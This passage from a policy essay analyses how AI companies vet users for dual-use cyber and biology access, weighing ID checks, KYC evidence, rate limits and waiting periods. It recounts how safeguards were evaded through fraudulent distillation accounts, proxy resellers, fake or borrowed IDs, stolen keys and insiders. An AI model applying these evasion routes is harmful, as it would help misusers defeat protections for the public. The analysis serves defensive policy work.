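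If the application fails, the impostor can reapply after seven days, under a rule that exists so that honest applicants can return with better evidence. If, for illustration, each attempt had a 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one of five attempts would succeed is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If each review met its two-week target, five reviews and the four one-week waits between them would take 14 weeks. The 41% figure assumes that reviewers judge each application afresh. Later attempts would be much less likely to succeed if reviewers compared them with the earlier ones.

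The impostor's simpler option is to apply for Defense Access, for which Anthropic doesn't require certificates or client references. The impostor would have to hand over a government ID, real or false, and accept data retention, and would get help with confirming flaws but not with building exploits. An opportunistic misuser would probably decide that this isn't worth it. For a determined one, success would depend on whether Anthropic can detect a borrowed identity.

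An impostor and a small firm look alike at first because neither has a reputation. Honest firms can easily provide evidence that they are legitimate only after they have been in business long enough to collect it, so a new one has no quick way to show that it isn't an impostor.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI began its trusted access scheme as a pilot in February 2026, announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. It now runs the scheme under the name Daybreak, with two levels that require approval. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking that fixes work. Daybreak Red is for authorised security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities.

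Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Red is open to approved businesses, though some individuals have it as an exception. OpenAI considers applicants' identity, their intended use and how much they could strengthen others' security, an approach similar to differential access. Signing a contract or buying a subscription doesn't guarantee approval.

The level of approval determines which models refuse less.

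| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing approved users only |
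| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception applies to Blue users whose organisation also has approval for Red. For them, GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.1 models refuse fewer requests as well.

A lone researcher with Blue therefore gets looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on GPT-6 Astra or anything newer. Anthropic lets a lone researcher use its newest Mythos model, but only for defensive tasks. Anthropic mainly restricts the kind of work, while OpenAI also restricts the strength of the model. OpenAI's approach is safer if classifiers often mistake attacks for defence, because each mistake then gives away less capability. But it leaves independent researchers with older tools than a well-resourced attacker might have.

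After approving a user, OpenAI leaves the looser safeguards off until someone turns them on. An administrator first enables Daybreak for particular employees or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, each user must then turn on a switch before making a request, or they get the usual refusals. The switch would barely slow down a thief who has taken over an account. It mainly keeps the looser safeguards away from the rest of a company's traffic, such as a public chatbot, where OpenAI forbids them. GPT-6 Cyber has a stronger barrier, because API requests must come from a network address that the organisation has registered in advance.

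OpenAI has put more effort into protecting accounts. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device since 1 September 2026. A passkey is a cryptographic secret that replaces a password, and keeping it on a security key or similar device makes it much harder for a fake website to capture or a thief to copy. Members can use any compatible security key. Those who don't comply keep their ChatGPT accounts but fall back to standard access.

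The passkey complements the identity check. To join, individuals submit a government ID and go through know-your-customer checks run by a contractor, Persona. OpenAI also considers signals such as the state of their device. This connects the account to a person on the day they apply. The passkey then makes it likely that whoever logs in months later is the same person, or at least holds that person's key. In terms of the email example, a misuser can't easily shift the burden of the check onto an honest member by hijacking their account. When OpenAI announced an earlier version of the rule in May, organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing.

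### Biology

For the riskiest biology, neither company has a programme for individuals comparable to Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. The difference may come from what a misuser could gain. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor abilities unavailable elsewhere. In the choice rule, this makes the alternative (a) worth very little, so the margin v − a is wide and a misuser would put up with a great deal of friction. A few forms would deter hardly anyone. But a misuser whom the company turns away has no comparable alternative, so strict checks prevent more harm here than in areas where rival models are nearly as good.

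Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions going to a weaker model, and expected this to frustrate honest users. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules that the rerouting classifier learns from, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology reroutings fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The change mainly helped people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

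That experience qualifies Wybitul's claim that requiring verification would cause minimal loss. Wybitul calculated that even if a company demanded verification for every question about pathogens, only 0.85% of all requests would meet the extra friction, compared with about 0.5% that an existing classifier refuses by mistake. The average loss is small, but nearly all of it would fall on the same people, such as virologists, who would run into the check all the time. Wybitul's scheme would at least let them get past the block by proving their credentials, which Anthropic's first version did not.

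Anthropic has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research and development, with safeguards that permit more biology work. Approval for security work under the Cyber Verification Program doesn't loosen the biology safeguards at any level.

OpenAI has a separate family of models for the life sciences, GPT-Rosalind, which helps with tasks such as analysing genetic data and planning experiments. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations can apply for access if they have an Enterprise or Business agreement with the company. Laboratories at American universities can also apply through an academic plan, which doesn't include the API. The head of the laboratory or a designated lead must apply. University laboratories in other countries can't use this plan and would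 need an institutional agreement. A university email address isn't enough to get access, since an approval doesn't extend to every department.

Access has two levels, Discovery and Research. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading the literature and interpreting protocols, and uses an older model under stricter monitoring. Research is for frontier work and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited number of approved organisations can use. Moving from Discovery to Research requires another review.

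Getting through the process involves several people.

1. A member with authority to represent the organisation verifies it and describes the research and the intended use.
2. OpenAI reviews the application and decides which level the organisation qualifies for.
3. A verified owner or administrator accepts the terms and the prices and authorises activation.
4. In Enterprise workspaces, an owner then creates a role with access to the model and assigns it to the approved users.

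Each step gives somebody in the organisation a chance to object, a check that an individual applying alone would not face. This may be another reason for dealing only with institutions. A lone misuser at a university would have to persuade or deceive a colleague with authority to sign.

Organisations that want to use OpenAI's general models for biology with fewer refusals can also apply for trusted access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires, among other conditions, a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. It also asks applicants to confirm their controls against misuse by insiders, including channels for reporting misconduct and a named person who monitors how staff use the access. Customers must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours, and agree to cover OpenAI's liability to third parties if someone uses their login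 details in breach of the terms.

These contract terms shift part of the monitoring to the customer, which knows its own staff and can see what they do in the laboratory, as OpenAI can't. They also make applying harder, and a start-up with two scientists would struggle to supply a separate overseer. In its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a scheme for selected institutions, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

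### When ordinary Claude users have to show ID

People who never apply for special access may also have to verify their identity. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Anthropic began asking some consumer accounts for a government ID and a live selfie in April 2026. Anthropic formally set out the practice in a change to its privacy policy on 8 July, which covers both free and paid accounts.

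Most use of Claude doesn't involve an identity check. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine platform integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons. These grounds are broad, so users would find it hard to predict when they will be asked.

Users need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone with a camera in case Anthropic asks for a selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies, digital IDs, student cards or employee badges. Users verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anyone whose documents fail the check can try again several times. Most failures come from problems such as a blurred photograph.

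Persona, a contractor that OpenAI also uses, collects and holds the images. Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems but can view the records through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and doesn't train models on it. Passing the check gives an ordinary user no new permission for dual-use requests. Applicants to the Cyber Verification Program start with the same ID check, and Anthropic then also considers what they do for a living.

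## What can an identity check establish, and what does it miss?

Anthropic and OpenAI both ask applicants for government ID, but ID can't establish how an applicant will use the model, which is what the companies most need to know. A company that vets its customers is trying to answer four questions, and its evidence is weaker for each successive question.

When an applicant claims to be a virologist at a university, the company can first check whether this person exists. A passport is good evidence of that, because a government checked the applicant's identity before issuing it, and forging one that passes inspection takes skill or money.

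The company also needs to know whether the person in the passport is the one using the account. A live selfie is good evidence of this, but only during the check. Afterwards the virologist could lend the login to a friend or have it stolen, which is why OpenAI also requires passkeys.

It is harder to confirm that the virologist belongs to the university, because the company must rely on the university's own records. A university email address may belong to a student or to someone who left last year. If the institution is a small firm, the applicant may have founded it and would then be vouching for themselves.

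No one issues a certificate for a user's purpose. A grant letter or a client's contract shows that someone approved a project, but the same project may serve defence or attack, and a virologist's intentions can change after the company approves access.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company is 99% sure the document is genuine. If it is, the company is 95% sure that the user is its holder. Given both, it is 90% sure of the user's affiliation, and given all three, it is 80% sure of the purpose. Its confidence in all four is then 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 68%. Perfect document checks would raise that figure by less than one percentage point, while raising confidence in the purpose from 80% to 90% would bring it to 76%.

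### How a check reduces harm anyway

An identity check can prevent some harm even if the company never learns what an applicant intends. The simplest way is deterrence, since misusers who give their real names risk arrest. This works only if the name identifies the right person and police are willing to pursue them, so it does little against state-backed groups.

Names also let a company turn away people already known to be dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests comparing applicants with lists of known terrorists, searching the news for them and looking at their past requests to the model. These checks find only people who have already been caught or suspected. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' estimate, who has little money or experience, would probably have a clean record.

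The remaining benefit is that bans last longer. If anyone can open an account with a new email address, a banned misuser can be back within minutes. Suppose monitoring catches each harmful request with probability r, and the company then closes the account. A misuser gets on average (1 − r)/r harmful answers from each identity. If a new identity costs c, each answer costs

c × r / (1 − r).

If an identity costs $90 and monitoring catches one request in ten, a misuser gets nine answers per identity on average, at $10 each. If monitoring catches half of requests, the price rises to $90 per answer. Without an identity check, a new identity costs almost nothing, and without monitoring, no requests are caught, so either measure is worth little here without the other.

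*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, argues that strict know-your-customer (KYC) checks would let a company give verified virologists dual-use help, deter misusers, and revoke a misuser's access in a way that is hard to undo. It does not include finding known offenders among the expected benefits. The argument is sound if checks are as strict as the paper assumes, but the paper also lists validating KYC information among its "wicked problems", open-ended ones that technical fixes don't settle. It also suggests keeping safeguards on new anonymous accounts and removing them for business customers, which treats belonging to a company as if it were evidence of a user's purpose.

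Shah and colleagues want applicants to state their intended use for review, much as universities review risky experiments. They also want the company to keep checking whether the applicant's requests match that statement, so the reviewer doesn't have to judge intentions correctly at the start. They call mechanisms for vetting users "a relatively mature idea in other industries" and point to banks. American rules require banks to form a reasonable belief that they know each customer's true identity, and to look more closely at riskier customers, for instance by finding out who really owns a company. The rules are mature, but researchers who tested whether firms follow them got less encouraging results.

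### Asking 3,771 firms for an untraceable company

A shell company is a company with no real business. Most have legitimate uses, such as holding assets, but one that nobody can trace to its owner makes it easy to launder money or evade sanctions. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international body that sets rules against money laundering, requires that investigators be able to trace every company to the people who control it. In practice, tracing depends on the firms that set up companies for customers, which are supposed to ask those customers for proof of identity.

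In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms do ask. Posing as consultants from various countries, the researchers sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries. Every email requested a confidential company, but the researchers randomly varied the rest to compare how firms treated different customers. Some emails came from a supposed citizen of a rich country with little corruption. Others came from someone supposedly in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or from someone who claimed to work for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia and to come from a country associated with terrorism.

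Half of the firms that replied did not ask for certified photo identification, and about half of those asked for no photo identification at all. A certified copy of a passport gives a firm some assurance that the passport belongs to the customer, while a plain scan mainly shows that the customer has an image of a passport, which may be someone else's.

The riskier profiles did not reliably make firms more careful. When the customer looked corrupt, fewer firms replied, but the rate at which firms asked for proper identification also fell. Findley and colleagues suspect that the careful firms were the ones that stopped replying. The terrorism profile reduced offers without identification, but it also reduced the number of firms that followed the rules properly. Offering to pay extra lowered compliance. Telling firms about international law made no significant difference, while attributing the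 rules to the American tax authority reduced the number of firms that broke them, perhaps because firms thought the authority might act.

Findley, Gullo and colleagues repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches, after governments had introduced stricter rules on company ownership (*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, 2022).

| Firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
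| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for none | 8.7% | 10% |

Findley and colleagues use the last row to calculate a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach before one offers a company without identification. The count is one divided by the share of such offers, and it fell from about 11 to 10. They put little weight on this change because the two rounds used different lists of firms, but they see no sign of improvement. In the earlier round, the count was above 25 in offshore tax havens and only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, whose members had done much to write the rules.

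Several governments now require companies to declare their owners on a public register. This popular reform may have added little because it collected names without checking them. The British register, for example, asked for no proof and included an entry for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven.

Banks did not do much better. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up real shell companies, some of which looked like risks for corruption, terrorism or tax evasion, and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but they replied, offered accounts and properly identified the owner at about the same rates for risky and harmless companies. Those rates also barely changed with how much money the customer offered, which makes greed a poor explanation. The researchers think bank staff may simply follow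 a routine.

Customers can also choose their bank. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied the suspicious activity reports that American banks file with the government, and concluded that lax banks and criminal customers tend to find each other. Someone who wants to misuse a dangerous AI capability might likewise look for the provider with the weakest check.

None of these studies measured how much crime KYC prevents. Launderers hide what they do, so nobody has a reliable total to compare with a world without checks. In 2019, FATF's executive secretary put the failure rate of banks' preventive measures at 100%, and in 2021 its president complained that banks make sure forms are filled in correctly but overlook the real risks. More hopefully, Findley and colleagues found that firms followed the rules more often in jurisdictions with stricter laws, although the law explained only about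 17% of the variation.

An AI company that reviews a few thousand applicants for a dangerous capability is better placed to vet them than a firm that sells shell companies by email. It can look at each case, and its reputation would suffer if an approved customer caused a disaster. But it also earns money from the customers it approves, and its reviewers could slip into the same routine of collecting documents. Outsiders could test the company's checks by copying the shell company experiment, sending in invented applicants of varying risk and counting how many are approved.

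### Accounts under false names

The best-documented cases of people getting past AI companies' account controls involve distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. AI companies do this legitimately with their own models, but competitors have also done it covertly to copy models without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Much of the traffic went through proxy services, which resell access to people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees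 had also found ways around its restrictions.

The fraudsters most often exploited the special routes for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups. A company that offers easier terms to students or researchers has to decide who qualifies, and if it accepts weak evidence, a false claim is the easiest way to get access. Anthropic responded by strengthening verification on those routes.

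Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026, or roughly 1,150 exchanges per account. Even if each identity had cost $100, a hypothetical price, the expense would have been about nine cents an exchange. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that after the company banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

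In the formula for bans, r is so low for distillers that they can afford new identities. Their individual requests look harmless. One example from Anthropic only asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and a reviewer would see nothing wrong with it until thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Someone who asks for help with a dangerous virus is much easier to notice, so bans should cost that person more.

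Anthropic produced these figures about its competitors, and they cover only the accounts it caught. They are also limited evidence about document checks, because Anthropic began asking some consumers for ID only in April 2026 and doesn't report how many of the fraudulent accounts had ever faced such a request. Many may have needed only an email address and a payment card.

Anthropic now uses ID checks partly to screen accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. Its systems can require these accounts to verify their identity, and it bans those that fail. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said that this applies to a small subset of accounts that Anthropic has flagged but not banned, and gives their owners a way to appeal. Checking flagged accounts seems sensible because most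 honest users are never checked, while a reseller with thousands of accounts may have to find a face and an ID document for each one flagged.

Anthropic hasn't seen any attempt to distil its Mythos models, which are not open to the public. Vetted access may have kept the distillers out, but the public models may also have given them most of what they wanted, so the absence of attempts is only mild evidence that vetting works.

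### Forged, borrowed and resold identities

People get past identity checks in a few broad ways, and each defeats a different part of the check. A forged document describes someone who doesn't exist or alters the details of someone who does, and a company can catch it by examining it closely or checking with the issuer. Stricter inspection doesn't help when someone uses their own real document to pass the check for somebody else.

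In 2009 Thai forces seized a cargo plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran. Findley and colleagues recount how investigators traced the shell company that had hired the plane to its sole director, Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who worked as a cook at a Burger King in Auckland. A firm that set up companies had paid Lu about fifteen dollars for each one, and Lu signed whatever papers the firm provided. Lu apparently knew nothing about the weapons. The documents named a real person, but investigators could not get any further with that name.

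Uren, drawing on a profile of the market by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that something similar happens with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so intermediaries supply customers there with accounts. They make fake IDs, and if those fail, agents recruit real people in low-income countries to pass the check in person. The need for recruits suggests that the check catches some forgeries. Yet customers can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, because the resellers cover their costs by using up free credits, selling records of customers' conversations, and sometimes secretly substituting a cheaper model. Identity checks may have raised the resellers' costs, but not by enough to make access expensive for customers.

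Most of those buyers are not serious misusers. Uren mentions students, professors, developers and hobbyists. But one verified account holder can give all of them access. Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers through a relay, and they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic would have learned nothing about that customer by verifying the account holder.

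In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, many of them virologists at civilian and military institutions in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Needing new identities didn't stop the operator, but the disruption took up its time, and its later activity gave Anthropic a clearer picture of the network.

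Business accounts need as much care as personal ones, although *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a company could remove safeguards for them. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's rightful owner could have passed any identity check. Anthropic's rule that Defense Access customers replace their keys every seven days would have limited the thieves' access to a week, unless they could also steal the replacement. MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection, so checking only the shell company's registration would not have revealed MiniMax's involvement.

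### The insider

An insider is someone the company verifies correctly who misuses the access anyway. Better documents can't prevent this because the name is real, the account is theirs, the employer confirms the job, and the stated purpose may even be true at the time of the check.

Approving whole organisations makes a malicious insider more likely. If one approved user in a thousand were willing to misuse the tool (an invented figure), a full Red Team Access team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999⁷⁵), and a hundred such teams would include seven or eight on average. Anthropic relies on the organisation's background checks to lower that risk, but it sees only the organisation's statement that it runs them.

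A good record doesn't rule out bad intentions either. One of the attackers in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If that is true, the attacker had the kind of public credit that reviewers accept as evidence of honest security work.

The rules for handling the most sensitive biological information account for the risk of misuse by insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues note that staff with access are vetted and then continuously monitored. Shah and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for AI, in which companies compare a user's requests over time with the user's stated purpose. A penetration tester's requests about one client's systems would fit that purpose, but requests to probe an unrelated hospital at night would not. The comparison is harder in biology, because weakening a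 virus and strengthening it draw on much of the same knowledge.

Anthropic's biology cases from 2026 show how much a user can hide. The users in every case were evading its regional restrictions, so none was an approved insider, but several were working scientists at real institutions, and Anthropic doesn't assert that they meant harm. One researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. Anthropic's classifiers let most of that work through by design, because their purpose is to stop novices from building known weapons. The company concluded that the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, with enough data retention to spot misuse.

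Some insiders may not know they are doing harm. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real aim only after promotion to an inner circle. A junior microbiologist there could have answered every question on an application form truthfully, including the one about purpose. To find anything wrong, a reviewer would probably have had to compare the work of several laboratories.

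## What do rate limits and waiting periods buy?

Rate limits and waiting periods still work even if a reviewer never finds out that an approved applicant has bad intentions or that someone else is using the account. A rate limit holds an impostor to the same number of requests as everyone else, and a waiting period delays dishonest applicants along with honest ones. The delay helps only if someone uses the extra time or the misuser loses interest.

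### How a cap gives monitoring time to work

Suppose someone needs 2,000 answers from a model to finish a harmful project, and the company limits each account to 50 requests a day. With one account, the project takes 40 days. If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting the account each day, the chance that the account goes undetected for all 40 days is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

The misuser could open ten accounts and finish in four days. That still adds up to 40 account-days, so monitoring still has a 13% chance of missing all ten accounts. But banning one account would no longer end the project. The misuser would lose at most the 150 answers that account had left. The table below assumes that the company closes an account at the end of the day it notices the account, and that the misuser doesn't open replacements.

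| Accounts | Days to finish | Chance of going unnoticed | Average answers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 40 | 13% | 870 |
| Ten, closed one at a time | 4 | 13% | 1,850 |
| Ten, all closed when one is noticed | 4 | 13% | 1,090 |

With ten separate accounts, the misuser gets more than 90% of the answers. If the company closes all ten as soon as it notices one, the misuser gets just over half. To do that, it has to link the accounts, for example through a shared payment card, device or identity document. A cap on each account is therefore weak without some check on identity.

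The example assumes a fixed chance of detection each day, as if the company audited a sample of accounts daily. If monitoring instead checks each request separately, a 5% chance of detection per 50 requests is about one in a thousand per request, and spreading the requests over 40 days doesn't raise the total chance of detection. Without a cap, the misuser could send all 2,000 requests within minutes, and the chance of detection would still be 87%.

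A rate limit can give reviewers time to close a misuser's account before the misuser gets every answer they want. If a misuser wants 2,000 answers and a person takes three days to confirm an alarm before closing the account, a cap of 50 answers a day limits the misuser to 150 more during the review, whereas an uncapped misuser would already have all 2,000. A cap therefore matters most when review is slow. It adds little if an automated system can block the account at once, and if nobody is monitoring the account, the misuser still gets all 2,000 answers by day 40.

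Some AI safety researchers argue that monitoring can stop most harmful projects even if it misses most harmful requests, because a misuser has to get past it many times. If someone needed 100 answers to make a biological weapon, and monitoring caught 5% of these requests, the chance of getting all 100 would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. But if 200 people tried, about one would succeed on average, so a company that saw many attempts would have to tighten its monitoring.

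The argument also depends on how many answers the harm requires. Skilled criminals already break into computers for money, and a model mainly saves them labour. The damage they do with it grows with the number of requests, so a cap limits it directly. A biological attack might need only hundreds of answers, which a patient person could collect under most caps. If a model became so much better than human experts that a handful of answers were enough, any cap low enough to help would be too strict for honest users to accept.

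### The limits OpenAI publishes

AI companies' published rate limits are far looser than 50 requests a day, because they mostly serve another purpose. OpenAI's *Rate limits* says the company caps use to stop people from flooding its systems, share capacity fairly and manage server load. In late November 2026, OpenAI had a free tier and three paid tiers, and moved customers up automatically as their total purchases grew.

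| Tier | Total credit purchases | Monthly usage limit | Requests a minute, GPT Astra and Sol models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | $500 | 5,000 |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 10,000 |
| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 15,000 |

On the lowest paid tier, the misuser in the example could send all 2,000 requests in 24 seconds. OpenAI also caps tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, at a million a minute on that tier. If each request used 5,000 tokens, the project would take ten minutes.

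Even a cap of 50 exchanges a day per account wouldn't have hindered the largest known offenders much. The operators whom Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged roughly 1,150 exchanges per account, which would take about 23 days under that cap.

OpenAI used to require a waiting period as well as a minimum payment for some usage tiers. A thread on its developer forum, *What is tier system in one ai*, quotes the old rule for the top tier as $1,000 paid and at least 30 days since the first successful payment. Another thread, *Daily request limit erroneously exceeded*, quotes $50 and seven days for a lower tier. The current tiers have no waiting period.

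Purchase thresholds and account-age conditions create quite different kinds of friction. A purchase threshold costs a heavy user almost nothing, since they get credits they were going to spend anyway, so it isn't really an ordeal. An age condition makes users wait for higher volume, and the burden falls mainly on banned misusers, who must wait another 30 days with each new account, while honest customers wait only once. A misuser who plans ahead can open accounts a month early, but then has to guess how many they will need. OpenAI doesn't explain why it dropped the age condition. The wait may have put off too many good customers.

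OpenAI gives stricter advice to developers who build products on its models. To protect against high-volume misuse, it suggests setting a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user and considering a hard cap or manual review for anyone who exceeds it. A developer who knows that a normal customer sends 20 requests a day can set a much tighter limit than OpenAI, whose customers range from students to large companies.

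### What happened when gun buyers had to wait

Nobody has published a test of waiting periods for AI capabilities, but economists have studied waiting periods for guns. Some American states make handgun buyers wait before collecting the gun. In 2013 the wait ranged from 48 hours in Wisconsin to 14 days in Hawaii, and 33 states had no waiting period.

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses every change in state waiting-period laws between 1970 and 2014. It compares the change in deaths in states that introduced a wait with the change in other states over the same years, a method called difference-in-differences. This method accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends, but not for other changes, such as in policing, that happened in the same states at the same time. Luca and colleagues estimate that waiting periods cut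 gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by 7% to 11%. The homicide result held up when they allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend, but the suicide result did not.

States that choose to pass a gun law may differ from those that don't, so Luca and colleagues also looked at states that had no choice. From 1994 to 1998, the federal Brady Act required a background check on anyone buying a handgun from a licensed dealer, and a five-day wait to give the police time to do it. Nineteen states had a waiting period only because of this law. Gun homicides there also fell by 17%, and gun suicides fell by 6%. Killings without guns did not change significantly, so people don't seem to have switched to other weapons.

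Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, used the same method on the years from 1990 to 2013 but found that delays had no significant effect on homicides. They also found that delays reduced gun suicides by 2% to 5%, with no significant rise in other suicides. The two teams studied overlapping years and many of the same laws, so their disagreement suggests that the homicide estimate depends on which years and other factors the researchers include. Koenig and Schindler (2018), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides*, reached an estimate between the two by studying a six-month surge in demand for guns that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states with a delay, and homicide rates there were 3% lower.

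RAND, a research organisation, has tried to settle such disputes by grading all the evidence. The fifth and last scheduled edition of its review covers 207 studies (RAND, 2026). *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano, 2026) reports that RAND finds moderate evidence, a level below its top grade, that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides. RAND finds only limited evidence that they reduce gun homicides and overall suicides. The stronger evidence for total homicides than for gun homicides is odd, since a delay in buying guns should mainly affect gun homicides. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality*, which covers six kinds of gun law, found that the effects of individual laws after five or more years were generally small and very uncertain.

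The most consistent finding is that gun suicides fall under waiting periods, though estimates of the fall vary. A 2026 paper by Hadah and co-authors puts it at 12%. *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026), from the data archive ICPSR, describes work by Arnold and Priestley, who found a fall of about 5% in gun suicides and 2% in all suicides. They also found that waiting periods had their largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one, where shops with no wait were farther away.

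### Why a delay works on impulse

A waiting period might prevent deaths because a dangerous mood passes before the buyer gets the gun, or because fewer people end up owning guns. Edwards and colleagues think the first mechanism explains the fall in suicides. Many of the guns used in suicides were bought recently, and some people act within hours of first thinking about suicide. Most people who survive a very serious attempt eventually die of something else, so a short delay can prevent a suicide rather than postpone it.

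Homicide is different because most criminals report getting their guns through theft, friends, relatives or private sales, so a wait at the gun shop doesn't affect them. This makes the finding of no effect on homicides plausible, but Luca and colleagues could still be right, since some killings follow a sudden quarrel and a quick purchase.

If delays work by interrupting impulsive acts, they should help most where people act most impulsively. *Impulsivity, Firearm Purchase Delay Laws, and Suicides* (2024), an NBER summary of research by Donohue, Cai and Ravi, reports that delay laws cut gun suicides by 6.1% among people aged 21 to 34 and had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect on older people. Older people are more likely to own a gun already, but the pattern remained after the researchers accounted for gun ownership. However, Hadah and co-authors found the opposite, with a fall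 of 40% among people over 55. There is more agreement that delays prevent some suicides than about which age groups benefit most.

The same delay can greatly weaken one person's motive to do harm and hardly affect another's. Suppose an angry person's wish to do harm halves every day. After a five-day wait, only about 3% of it is left. If a more committed person's wish halves every six months, about 98% is left after the same wait.

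Most of the feared misuse of AI looks like the second case. The novice whom Clymer and colleagues model spends more than two weeks on an attempt, and making a weapon would take much longer, so a five-day wait at the start would change little. A wait could do more against an employee who was fired that morning and wants to wreck the company's systems by evening, but nobody knows how common such people are among those who misuse AI. They could also avoid the wait if they found another model without one, as a gun buyer who lives near a state border might by buying in the next state.

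Waiting periods can also hurt legitimate users with urgent needs. A hospital's security team responding to a break-in may need help within hours, and help that comes five days later has lost most of its value. A waiting period would hurt that team about as much as it hurts the angry employee. The team can avoid the delay by getting approval before anything goes wrong, but only if the wait applies to opening the account and not to each request.

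Suppose the company held every answer on a dangerous topic for a day so that someone could review it. A misuser who could write down all the questions in advance would lose only one day. But someone whose laboratory work keeps going wrong can't ask the next question until they have tried the last answer. If the project took 40 such steps, the wait would add 40 days, as in the example of the cap. An honest scientist with the same kind of problem would also lose 40 days, so the company would need to limit such waits to very few topics.

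Some waiting periods exist because checks take time. The Brady Act's five-day wait was meant to give police time to investigate gun buyers. In 1998 an instant computerised check replaced it, and many states then dropped the wait. Vetted access to AI models now involves a similar delay, from about two days to several weeks. If companies learn to verify applicants in seconds, that delay will disappear, along with any cooling-off effect it had.

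### Project Glasswing

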